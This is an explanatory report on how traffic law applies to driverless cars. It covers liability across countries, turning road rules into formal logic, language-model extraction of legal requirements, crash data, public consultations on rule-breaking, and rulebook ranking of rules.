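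In Germany, the passenger is not responsible either, but it is harder to say who is, because the ban on the turn applies to a driver and there is none under the law. The supervisor would be at fault if they had approved the turn, which they did not, or ignored a warning that required action. The keeper might be at fault if it had neglected maintenance and the car missed the sign because of a dirty camera. If the error was in the software, the authorities could take action against the manufacturer and review the vehicle's approval, though that would be a drastic response to one wrong turn. Compensation would be simpler, because if the car had hit someone, the keeper would generally be liable even if it had done nothing wrong, and compulsory insurance would cover the claim.

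In Britain, once the Act is fully in force, the turn would count against the self-driving entity. The regulator could ask why the software missed the sign and whether other cars would do the same. The licensed operator would face sanctions only if it had failed in its own duties, for instance by not passing on a warning that the map was out of date.

The answers change if the sleeper is in the driver's seat of a private car whose system sometimes needs a person to take over. Texas law reserves the term "automated driving system" for systems that can do all the driving without human supervision or intervention, so the sleeper would remain an ordinary driver and could be ticketed for the turn. In Germany, the sleeper is also still the driver and has broken the duty to stay alert. The sleeper would be to blame for the turn as well if an alert person should have stepped in. In Britain, the immunity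 would cover the turn unless the car had already signalled the sleeper to take over and the sleeper had not responded in time. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report the Act largely follows, still expected a user-in-charge to stay awake.

The British solution handles the turn best, because it holds responsible the company that can correct the software, without requiring proof that a particular person was careless. But it depends on a regulator with enough staff to investigate. The Texas solution is cheaper to run, and for robotaxis it will usually hold the same company responsible.

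### Duties that need a person

A car can obey a no-left-turn sign, a speed limit or a traffic light with no one on board, and it can also indicate and give way. These rules describe what the vehicle should do, and it makes no difference to a pedestrian whether a person or a computer applied the brakes. Rules about looking are only slightly harder to apply. A driver checks the mirror to see what is behind the car, and a rear camera can do the same job. Singapore's technical guidance for automated vehicles therefore says that the duty to check the mirror before changing lanes does not apply to them.

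A driving licence shows that the holder passed a test and lets an officer identify the driver, and the state can take it away. Texas law treats the automated driving system as licensed, which removes the legal obstacle without testing the system. A 2025 law also requires companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially. This is closer to the approach in Germany and Britain, where an approval replaces the driving test and the authorities can withdraw it. Identification is the simplest function to replace, because an officer can learn more from a number plate and a company telephone number than from a licence.

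Obeying a police officer is partly a driving task. The Vienna convention requires road users to follow the instructions of officials directing traffic, and these instructions take priority over signs and lights. Software therefore has to recognise a raised hand and tell an officer from a bystander waving at a friend. Waymo's recent recall, which covered intersections where a person directs traffic by hand, suggests this is still difficult. Spoken orders are even harder. A human driver would immediately understand an officer's order to reverse, mount the kerb and wait behind the fire engine.

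DeGeurin reports that as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews responding to a shooting in Austin in 2026. Texas names the owner as the operator, so the police know whom to blame afterwards, but getting the cars out of the way requires company staff who can answer at once and have the means to act. Since July 2026, California has required companies to provide a telephone line for emergency services and a way to talk to someone through the car, and to direct their vehicles out of an area when officials order it.

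Duties after a crash are the hardest to transfer. Under Article 31 of the Vienna convention, a driver involved in an accident must stop, try to keep the site safe, give their identity on request and, if someone is injured, notify the police and stay. A car can stop, stay where it is and place a call, but it first has to detect the accident. DeGeurin describes a Waymo that drove over an exploding firework in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 with two passengers inside. They smelled smoke and got out at the next intersection.

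Texas law requires the automated vehicle itself, or any human operator, to comply with the state's ordinary rules on collisions, which include giving reasonable assistance to the injured, such as arranging transport to a hospital. A remote employee could call an ambulance, but neither the car nor the employee could press a cloth to a wound. Florida has adapted its rule to accept a call for help in place of direct aid. It exempts a fully autonomous vehicle from the driver's duty to give information and aid if the owner promptly reports the crash or the vehicle can alert the police by itself.

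An expert group at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, devised a thought experiment about this gap. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an empty driverless car hits her, and there are no witnesses. The group asked what the car should notice, record and report. Whether anyone at the scene has a legal duty to help her depends on the country. In Germany, it is an offence for anyone who comes across an accident not to help if they reasonably can, and this would apply even to a passenger who had just woken up in the back seat. England and most American states have no such general duty towards strangers. In Texas, a driver may be the only person the law would require to help Molly, and a passenger could legally stay in the car.

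## Turning traffic law into checks a machine can run

A driver who feels too close to the truck in front eases off the accelerator without calculating the distance. Software that checks the gap has to compare it with a number, and someone has to derive that number from the law. Formalisation is the work of rewriting a legal rule as a mathematical or logical condition that software can check.

Traffic law is easier to formalise than most law. Prakken (2017) points out in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* that the rules need to be precise because road users have to coordinate within seconds, and that the rules rarely depend on what a driver was thinking. Even so, formalising a one-sentence rule about following distance takes several decisions that no legislature has made.

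### How much distance is enough?

Germany's traffic code, the StVO, requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The rule gives no fixed distance. According to *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017), the right distance depends on the road surface, the speeds of both cars and, for human drivers, their response time.

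A minimum distance follows from some school physics. A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b covers a distance of v²/(2b) before it stops. The car behind does the same, but first it continues at full speed for its reaction time t. To stop without touching the leader, the follower needs a gap of at least

gap = v_f × t + v_f²/(2b_f) − v_l²/(2b_l)

where f stands for the follower and l for the leader. In words, the gap is the distance the follower covers while reacting, plus its stopping distance, minus the leader's stopping distance.

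Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and brake equally hard. Their braking distances cancel out, so the gap only has to cover the distance the rear car travels before it starts braking. That distance is 45 metres for a person who reacts in 1.5 seconds and 9 metres for a computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds.

The stopping distances don't always cancel out. If the follower is a loaded van that brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the leader brakes at 8, the van needs 19 metres more to stop. The required gap grows to 64 metres for the person and 28 metres for the computer. The computer's gap has tripled, so software that reacts quickly still needs a good estimate of the van's braking ability and the road surface.

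The formula can also give a gap that is too small, because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. Suppose a follower at 30 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared, behind a leader at 20 metres per second that brakes at only 4. Leaving reaction time aside, the follower needs 56 metres to stop and the leader needs 50, so the formula gives a gap of about 6 metres. But even with a gap of 10 metres, the follower would hit the leader after about 1.4 seconds, while both were still moving. The true minimum is 12.5 metres. Rizaldi and colleagues wrote a test that covers all the possible cases. They used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that, assuming constant braking, the test accepts every safe gap and rejects every unsafe one.

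The same sentence of law can therefore require a person to leave five times as much room as a machine must. The StVO describes a result, being able to stop, so the required distance depends on the driver's abilities, and lawmakers do not need a separate rule for driverless cars here. A rule that set the gap at two seconds would require 60 metres from both. So the objection that human rules are calibrated to human abilities is stronger against rules with fixed numbers than against open-textured ones.

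Enforcement is harder to adjust to a driver's reaction time. An officer who sees a car 9 metres behind another at 108 km/h cannot tell whether it is breaking the law without knowing how fast its driver, human or machine, reacts. Germany's schedule of fines avoids this problem by basing the minimum gap on speed alone. Above 80 km/h, it penalises drivers whose gap in metres is less than a quarter of their speed in km/h, which is 27 metres in this example. A driverless car could therefore keep a gap that is safe for its reaction time and still be fined.

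A developer that claims a faster reaction time gets permission to drive closer, so an approval authority would also need to verify the 0.3 seconds by measuring the whole delay from sensor to brakes, including in rain and with dirty cameras. A gap of 9 metres is enough only to avoid hitting the car ahead. It leaves little room for another driver who needs to change lanes before an exit, so a considerate developer might choose a longer gap than the formula requires.

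### A traffic rule in temporal logic

The distance formula applies to a single moment, but the legal duty to keep a safe distance lasts for the whole trip. The rule also needs an exception for when another car cuts in, because the car behind may then be too close through no fault of its own. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements whose truth changes over time.

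Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, express the distance rule roughly like this:

G (same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] cut-in ⇒ safe distance)

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the last three seconds", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". The whole formula means that whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start to cut in during the last three seconds, the car must keep a safe distance from it.

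Many times a second, software uses the positions and speeds from the car's sensors to check whether each condition is true or false. If a van cuts in and leaves a gap of 5 metres, the formula allows the car three seconds to fall back. If the gap is still 5 metres after that, the software reports a violation. The researchers chose the three seconds because the StVO does not specify a time.

Maierhofer and colleagues describe four steps for turning a statute into a formula. They first collect all the relevant law, court decisions and legal commentaries. They then rewrite the rule precisely in ordinary language, list the conditions that software must measure, and combine these conditions into a temporal logic formula. The ordinary-language version lets lawyers check the rule, since few of them read temporal logic.

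Court decisions can settle what a vague word means. For example, the StVO forbids drivers to endanger anyone behind them when moving into the left lane to overtake. Rizaldi and colleagues cite German decisions under which a driver may pull out even if the car behind has to slow down, as long as it can do so safely. They therefore translate "endanger" as failing to keep a safe distance from the vehicles behind, which lets them reuse the same distance test.

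Other phrases are harder to translate. After overtaking, a driver must return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues first took this literally, requiring the car to start merging the moment there was enough room. A simulated manoeuvre by an existing driving program followed the other overtaking rules but failed this one. They then weakened the formula to forbid only merging without enough room, and the same manoeuvre passed. But a car that stayed in the left lane forever would pass the weaker version too. A useful version would allow a short delay, perhaps two seconds, and somebody would have to choose its length.

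A computer-checked proof can show that a program applies a formula correctly, but not that the formula matches the law, which is a legal question. Rakow, Gil and colleagues (2025) warn in *From data-compliance to model-introspection* that existing monitoring frameworks rarely guarantee such a match.

Once a rule is a formula, engineers can use it to check a recorded trip or to reject an unlawful manoeuvre before the car carries it out. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model to make driving decisions and checks them against formalised rules, including the German distance rule. It doesn't simply put the rules in the model's prompt, because the model might interpret them ambiguously. Some versions of temporal logic also measure how well a car complies, as Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) explain in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*. A car with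 a gap of 12 metres where the rule requires 9 would have a margin of 3 metres, and a planner could try to keep that margin from shrinking.

### How often people break the formalised rules

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each lasting several seconds. Of these vehicles, 63% kept a safe distance throughout and 78% obeyed the speed rule, which includes a lower limit for trucks. Only 37% obeyed every rule tested.

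More than a third of the vehicles were too close even though the distance check used a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a machine rather than a human driver. With a realistic human reaction time, even more would have failed.

Results at junctions were similar. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff report that about 90% of vehicles recorded at two German junctions complied with the stop-sign rule. Most of those vehicles never passed a stop sign, though, so they complied automatically. The violators either rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line.

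Some of these drivers may have violated the formula without breaking the law. The formula required a car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line, while the German sign only requires drivers to stop and give way. A driver who stopped fully for two seconds would count as a violator under the formula.

Lawmakers have to decide whether to accept similar behaviour from driverless cars. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) aim for full compliance. They argue that developers usually scatter traffic rules across a car's software and should instead put them in one place, where formal methods can ensure that the car obeys them. In their view, developers can fully control whether a car complies unless other road users break the rules. This is plausible for a speed limit, but less so for rules that nobody has managed to formalise or when the sensors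 misidentify a stop sign.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act is less demanding. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), it counts a vehicle as travelling "legally" if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This standard is more realistic, but "acceptably low" is itself open to interpretation, so the regulator must decide how many illegal turns per million miles to accept.

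### What resists formalisation

A project described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) tried to cover all of German motorway driving. The researchers identified over 160 relevant rules in the StVO, Germany's road traffic regulations, and formalised 69% of them. Most of the rest only defined terms. Of the formalised rules, 62% were complete, and the others depended on terms that the researchers could not fully define.

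The project needed more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 of them, about half of which were vague legal concepts, left more than a third of the formalised rules incomplete, presumably because the same few terms appear in many rules. Agreeing on what a few dozen terms mean could therefore help a lot.

Prakken examined Dutch traffic law for features that make law hard to formalise, such as exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague terms and the need for common sense. Formal logic can handle exceptions and conflicts well when the law itself spells them out. For example, Dutch drivers must keep as far right as possible except in a motorway traffic jam or when a police officer instructs them otherwise, and a programmer can write both exceptions into the rule.

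Dutch law also settles many conflicts between rules in advance. Temporary signs override permanent ones, and traffic lights override right-of-way signs. If two speed limits apply, the lower one counts. A court may settle conflicts that the legislation doesn't cover. In 2002, the Dutch Supreme Court held that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, must give way to everyone else, regardless of the other priority rules. Some engineers also rank the rules by importance, so that a car can break a minor rule to obey a major one.

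But a check written in logic can apply only the exceptions that someone has written into it. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic, and it overrides more specific rules when following them would do so. Programmers cannot list every situation in which that might happen.

The same article can make excessive caution illegal. In 2015, police in California stopped one of Google's self-driving cars for going too slowly. Google had capped its speed at 25 miles per hour for safety, and the car was doing 24 in a 35 zone with a queue of traffic behind it. Software that checked only the speed limit would have found nothing wrong, but Prakken notes that the car would have violated article 5 in the Netherlands.

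Vague terms also appear in otherwise precise rules. A Dutch driver must stop at a yellow light unless the car is so close that stopping is "not reasonably possible". Computer scientists have developed methods for arguing about such terms from earlier court cases, but Prakken doubts that these methods would help a moving car, because the Dutch cases are too few and inconsistent.

Prakken's more promising suggestion is that the car needs only a policy that keeps it within the law, not the full legal meaning of a vague term. Government and industry could agree on such a policy. For example, Maierhofer and colleagues' German junction rules require a car to stop at a yellow light if it can do so without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, ignoring reaction time, a car more than about 24 metres from the junction would have to stop. A court might excuse a human driver who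 continued from 30 metres away, but a car following the policy would stop, so it would not need to predict the court's decision.

Common sense is harder to replace with a number. Dutch road users must not cut through a motorised funeral procession, and drivers must give way to people who have difficulty walking. Most people recognise both at a glance, but a car has to recognise them from sensor data. Drivers also need local knowledge. According to one Dutch court, bicycles without lights are not unusual at night in big cities such as Amsterdam, so a car programmed to assume that every cyclist obeys the law would drive poorly there. Image recognition has improved a lot since Prakken wrote in 2017, and some of these tasks must be easier now. A formula still cannot do them, because it can be applied only after something else has identified who is in the procession.

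Schmid, Schallau and colleagues (2025), in *A Qualitative Analysis of the German Road Traffic Regulations (StVO)*, found similar obstacles in the German code: vague wording, unstated assumptions and missing numbers. They recommend that future legislation be easier for machines to interpret. This could help programmers but would also affect human drivers. If the StVO required everyone to brake for a yellow light from 24 metres away, people would have to judge that distance at speed. An agreed technical standard for driverless cars, which is a form of adapted rules, would give programmers the number without changing the rule for humans. Courts would also have to respect the standard, or a car that followed it could still be found at fault.

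### Language models that read the traffic code

Formalising a whole traffic code by hand takes so long that researchers usually start with one part of it, such as motorway driving. They also have to revise their formulas whenever the law changes and write new ones for each country. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, used a language model to do much of this work for Chinese traffic law.

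The researchers divided four national traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of situation. They also listed 227 tags that describe a traffic scene, such as "T-intersection", and used the language model Qwen3-8B to match tags to provisions. To improve the matching without changing the model itself, they trained a short sequence of numbers for each tag, which the model processes along with the question as if it were extra words.

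When the car meets a new scene, the software lists the scene's tags and retrieves each provision whose tags are all present. The language model then sorts their requirements into things the car must do and things it must not do. At a work zone, for instance, the car might have to slow down and might not be allowed to park.

Jian and colleagues compared their method with other ways of using the same model. The table gives their main results, where 1 is a perfect score. The first column shows the share of the correct tags that each method found, the second shows the share of its chosen tags that were correct, and the third combines the two. The last two columns show how closely the resulting requirements matched those people had derived from the law.

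| Method | Correct tags found | Chosen tags that were correct | Combined tag score | Things the car must do | Things it must not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 | 0.234 | 0.152 |
| Model fine-tuned on the law | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Model with text search | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 | 0.364 | 0.321 |
| Jian and colleagues' method | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.772 |

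The plain model found nearly all the correct tags but added many wrong ones. For example, it often added "intersection" or "crosswalk" to provisions that mentioned traffic lights, even when neither appeared in the text. The software retrieves a provision only if all of its tags fit the scene, so it would not retrieve a red-light rule wrongly tagged "crosswalk" at any light without a crosswalk.

The plain model did well on questions from the driving licence exam, so it could recall a good deal of traffic law, but it had difficulty identifying which rules applied to a particular scene. This resembles the earlier finding that AI agents in office tasks often mentioned a regulation while breaking it, although those agents had identified that the rule applied.

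The last two columns come from 5,897 recorded traffic scenarios. Many had the same combinations of tags, so the researchers tested the methods on 896 distinct combinations. Their method scored roughly three times as high as the plain model on what the car must do and five times as high on what it must not do.

The improvement is large, but scores below 0.8 are too low for a car to rely on the method alone. The scores also measure how many words the output shares with the human version, so a requirement with the wrong speed could still score almost as well, although the mistake might matter a great deal on the road. All the comparisons used the same small model, and the much larger models now available might do better without the extra training.

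A language model therefore seems most useful for drafting the rules, which lawyers and engineers can then correct before any car uses them. Jian and colleagues have already attached such requirements to maps of more than 1,500 kilometres of road in nine areas of the United States and China where robotaxis operate. A traffic authority could check such a map road by road and update it when a law changes.

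### Twenty driving systems in a field test

Jian and colleagues also built a monitor that sits in the boot and checks the car's driving against the requirements in real time. They used it on 20 driving systems from leading research institutions at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads, but the other traffic was virtual, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. Experts confirmed the violations that the monitor reported.

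More than half of the 20 systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles, pedestrians at marked crossings and oncoming traffic at junctions without lights. Seventeen crossed lane markings illegally. Some crossed a double solid yellow line, while others changed lanes over a solid white line or straddled a dashed line for some time.

Jian and colleagues suspect that many of the systems treat other road users only as objects to avoid. Such a system would represent an ambulance by its size and speed, just as it would a delivery van, so it could avoid hitting the ambulance and still fail to let it through. A solid line is not a physical obstacle, so a system that checks only for a clear path may cross to the other side of the road. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by looking inside the systems.

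The percentages come from 15 scenarios that the organisers designed to provoke violations, so they do not measure how often driverless cars break the law in normal traffic. The organisers used road markings and virtual vehicles that moved at awkward moments, and they based the scenarios on real situations in which human drivers often break the rules. The 85% is the share of systems that committed such a violation at least once, so a car that crossed a line once counts the same as one that did so in every scenario. The systems also came from research institutions, so the results may not apply to commercial robotaxis, whose developers have had millions of trips to find and correct such errors.

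The test is better evidence that the monitor can detect violations involving several road users, and that research systems share certain weaknesses. It cannot show that these systems drive less lawfully than people, because no human drivers took part. On the German motorways, after all, 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule within a few seconds, even though nobody was trying to provoke violations. A regulator could learn more by testing human drivers in the same 15 scenarios and by running the monitor on ordinary robotaxi trips.

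## When a driverless car should break a traffic rule

Human drivers often break minor traffic rules, and a car that never does may surprise them. *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), a post from the Michigan Technology Law Review, gives the example of a driverless car joining a crowded highway where the only safe gap requires going 1 mile per hour over the limit. If its software treats the limit as absolute, the car may have to brake hard, which the drivers behind would not expect. The post concludes that it may be necessary to program some cars to break the law. Whether this is necessary depends on how often obeying the rules causes harm, and on who decides which violations are justified.

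### Rear-end crashes

The best-known evidence comes from California, where developers must report their automated vehicles' crashes and mileage. Goodall (2021) used these reports in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* and noted that in 73% of crashes in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the automated one from behind. Automated vehicles were hit this way 4.8 times as often as human drivers whose everyday driving was recorded in a study. According to Reed and colleagues, Goodall suspected that the cause was partly where, when and for how long the automated vehicles stopped at junctions. In a poster on the same data, Goodall added that the rate of these crashes had not visibly changed since reporting began in 2015, although developers kept improving their software.

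Newer crash data suggest the opposite. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, the Waymo cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers were, and they ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they count different crashes. California requires companies to report crashes that cause any amount of damage. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, about 22% of the total. Among crashes in which the automated vehicle was standing still, they kept 14%. Their count therefore leaves out most light taps on a stopped car, the kind of crash a hesitant car might provoke. Waymo's cars could be tapped more often than human-driven cars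 and still have fewer serious crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers all the US companies that file federal crash reports and compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate. In rear-end crashes that led to at least a minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead at 9% of the human rate and were hit from behind at 60% of the human rate, which gives a similar ratio of 15 to 100. The two results are not independent, because most of the driverless crashes in both studies involved Waymo cars.

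A low ratio could also arise if automated vehicles brake so abruptly that others hit them more often. Jang checked for this and found that automated vehicles in rear-end crashes were stopped at impact in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. The check is fairly weak, because a car that brakes hard for no good reason may still be moving when the next car hits it. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle was stopped in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven ones. It may have stopped to avoid the crash or stopped where nobody expected it to.

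Goodall's figure therefore no longer applies to robotaxis in serious crashes. But none of these studies measured how well the cars obeyed traffic rules. A car that waits too long at a junction is often more cautious than the law requires, so its developer could fix the problem without making the car break any rule. A better test would run the same software with and without a small speed tolerance and compare near misses.

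In late 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had trained its robotaxis to drive more assertively, which a Waymo manager described as necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy traffic. The crash data from Teoh and colleagues end in 2024, so they don't measure the effect of this change. Much assertive driving is legal, such as promptly taking one's turn at a four-way stop, but an illegal U-turn like the one in San Bruno is harder to defend as a way of fitting in with other drivers.

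### The British consultation on speeding and pavements

In November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise governments on law reform, asked when a driverless car should be able to depart from traffic rules. They received 178 responses from carmakers, insurers, police forces, charities and private individuals.

Of the 123 respondents who answered the question about speeding, about 60 said that a driverless car should never exceed the limit. A similar number would allow it in some situations, within the margin that police usually tolerate, which is 10% plus 2 miles per hour, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Nobody wanted driverless cars to go much faster than the limit on ordinary roads.

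Amey, an infrastructure company, described a car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down lorry appears ahead in the overtaking lane. The car may have to speed up to get past in time. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety replied to arguments of this kind that the software should avoid getting into such situations. In Amey's example, the car could drop back instead. This is a good reply for most overtaking, but it assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle far enough ahead and that no one has closed the gap behind the moving lorry.

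Supporters also argued that large differences in speed between vehicles cause collisions. The Transport Systems Catapult, an innovation centre, warned that any tolerance would become the new limit as manufacturers competed to make their cars attractive. This is a strong objection to a general tolerance, because a car that always drove at 35 would get its passengers home sooner. It is a weaker objection to a tolerance that applies only when the car is avoiding a collision, because that would not give manufacturers a selling point.

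In an RAC poll of 2,201 motorists, 85% said they would let a driverless car exceed the speed limit for safety, and 68% would allow it just to keep traffic flowing. The poll did not cover pedestrians and cyclists, who would bear much of the risk.

Of the 124 respondents who answered a question about mounting the pavement, 56% would allow a driverless car to do so to let an emergency vehicle pass, 52% to avoid a collision and 37% to keep traffic moving. Under the Highway Code, human drivers should avoid mounting the kerb for emergency vehicles, so a majority would let driverless cars do something the code discourages. Many argued that a driverless car should have the same options as a human driver.

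Opponents of letting driverless cars onto the pavement pointed out that a blind or deaf pedestrian might not notice the car coming, that hitting a kerb can burst a tyre, and that someone could step out of a garden where the sensors cannot see. The last two dangers mostly apply to a car that swerves at speed. A car that creeps onto an empty pavement to let an ambulance pass has time to stop, and one transport body proposed a speed limit of 5 km/h.

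The Metropolitan Police wanted the software to obey every law and let the person in charge on board decide when to break one. That does not work for a robotaxi whose only occupant is asleep in the back.

The commissions also asked whether a car could ever edge through a crowd blocking the road, at some risk to a person who did not move. Around 60 of the 125 people who answered were strongly against this, and around 30 made a case for it. Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles interact with pedestrians, argued that people will always step in front of a car if they know it will always stop, so the car would never get anywhere unless it posed a small but credible threat. The threat could be milder than injury, such as the increasingly loud warnings or sprayed water that one respondent suggested.

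The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not measure public opinion, but they show that even people who know the subject disagree about simple cases. The RAC Foundation, a research charity, added that human drivers face the same problem. Most people accept that a driver may swerve onto an empty footway to avoid a child, and the foundation wanted a wider debate about such choices for human drivers too.

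### Ethical goal functions

Reed and colleagues conclude from this disagreement that neither the current rules nor new ones written for driverless cars would be enough. The current rules rely on a driver's discretion, and no one could write new rules for every combination of road, weather and behaviour. Training a car on examples would not solve the problem either, because dangerous situations are rare in the data and the car would not learn why people consider one action better than another.

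They propose that legislators define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores each possible action by how well it serves what society values, with road safety first. To decide whether to mount the kerb, the car would estimate the results of both staying and moving, then choose the action with the higher score. Legislators would consult the public, test the function in simulations and revise it using evidence from real roads. Countries could choose different functions, and a car would switch to the local one when it crossed a border.

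Reed and colleagues reject the "ethical knob", which would let passengers set how far the car favours them over other people. A pedestrian might die because a passenger chose a selfish setting. They also don't want manufacturers to choose the setting, and say developers have asked for clear guidance.

Such a function would be hard to write, even for a simple case. Suppose a one-mile street has a limit of 20 miles per hour, and driving at 30 would save the passenger one minute but add a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. If the function counts only harm, 20 scores better than 30, 10 scores better than 20, and not driving at all scores best. Legislators would therefore have to include the value of travel time in the function.

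Suppose they value a life at £2 million and an hour of travel at £6. The extra risk then costs 2 pence and the minute saved is worth 10 pence, so the car would break the speed limit on every trip. A penalty of more than 8 pence for speeding would keep it at 20, but it would still speed if the passenger's time were valuable enough to outweigh the penalty.

Legislators could avoid this by making the car obey the ordinary rules and use the function only in emergencies. Reed and colleagues are wary of this because someone would have to define an emergency in advance, which is the problem they wanted to avoid. But without such a definition, the car would decide at every red light whether to stop, and other people could no longer count on it to do so. Reed and colleagues themselves stress that driverless cars must be predictable.

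Their proposal also doesn't settle the disagreement, because people who could not agree on whether a car may do 35 in a 30 zone are unlikely to agree on how many minutes of travel time are worth an injury. The best argument for the function is that it would make the trade-off public. The British government already puts a value of about £2 million on preventing a death when it decides which road schemes to fund. Simulating the function would also let legislators notice the speeding on the 20 mile-per-hour street before any real car did it.

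### A cyclist and a double yellow line

Most conflicts between rules are less dramatic than one involving a blocked ambulance. For *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* (2021), Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst held focus groups and online discussions with Bristol-area residents, who wanted to know how a driverless car would handle ordinary encounters, such as overtaking a cyclist or deciding whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Ricci and colleagues criticise the law commissions, and developers even more, for concentrating on rare exceptions when the everyday rules are unclear.

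For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts on automated vehicles about one such encounter, shown in a short video. An automated car carrying a passenger to an important meeting catches up with a cyclist going half as fast. A double yellow line forbids overtaking. The other lane is empty, but no safe place to pass is in sight.

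Only one expert, a specialist in law, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should cross the line, because a car that follows closely makes the cyclist nervous and holds up everyone behind. Others expected the passenger to lose patience and take the wheel. The interviewers asked what would happen next, and many of the 18 experts never said what should happen, so the other 17 can't all be counted as favoring crossing the line.

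The experts consistently put safety first and treated obedience to the law as conditional, but they disagreed about which choice was safer. One wanted to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another thought disrupting traffic was the greater risk. Suryana and colleagues therefore doubt that a fixed order of priorities would work.

Road authorities often paint solid centre lines where drivers cannot see far enough ahead to overtake, so an oncoming lane that looks empty is weak evidence that crossing is safe. Suppose a driverless car travels at 12 metres per second behind a cyclist travelling at 6, and must gain 30 metres on the cyclist to pass and pull back in. The car needs 5 seconds to do this and covers 60 metres in that time. An oncoming car at the same speed would cover another 60. The driverless car therefore needs to see at least 120 metres of clear road, plus a margin. If it can see only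 80, it should wait, even if the passenger is late.

### Ranking the rules

Some engineers resolve such conflicts by ranking the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy did this. The rules in a rulebook can come from local culture or customer expectations as well as traffic law, according to *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021).

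Each rule is a formula that scores how badly a manoeuvre violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed rule, for example, could multiply the time spent above the limit by the highest excess speed. With a yes-or-no score, a car that had to exceed the limit would get the same score however fast it went, so the rule would no longer restrain its speed.

The rulebook then gives some rules priority over others. If r(x) is the violation score of manoeuvre x under rule r, the definition is:

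x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

A manoeuvre may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. When all the rules are ranked in a single list, the software compares two manoeuvres on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, just as alphabetical order compares words one letter at a time.

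Suppose a truck has stalled half on the shoulder of a road with a double yellow line, leaving 2.5 metres of the lane free for a driverless car that is 2 metres wide. Nobody is coming the other way, and the local law forbids crossing the line even to pass an obstacle. The car can wait behind the truck, pass within its lane with half a metre of clearance, or move half a metre over the line to leave a full metre. The table scores the three options, with the most important rule at the top.

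| Rule | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not collide | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not stay blocked (1 if blocked) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep 1 metre from obstacles (metres short) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Do not cross the double line (metres over) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Waiting, squeezing past and crossing the line all score equally on the top rule, which is to avoid collisions. Waiting scores worst on the second rule because it leaves the car blocked. Of the two remaining manoeuvres, squeezing past scores worse on clearance, so the car crosses the line. If an oncoming motorcycle made a collision likely, crossing would score worst on the top rule and the car would squeeze past instead.

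With the same four rules and the same scores, the car can choose any of the manoeuvres, depending on how the rules are ranked. If the line ranks above clearance, the car squeezes past the truck. If both the line and clearance rank above the rule about staying blocked, it waits. Censi and colleagues found a similar effect with a planner for a real test vehicle. When they ranked clearance above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to pass a stationary vehicle. When they swapped the two rules, the path stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

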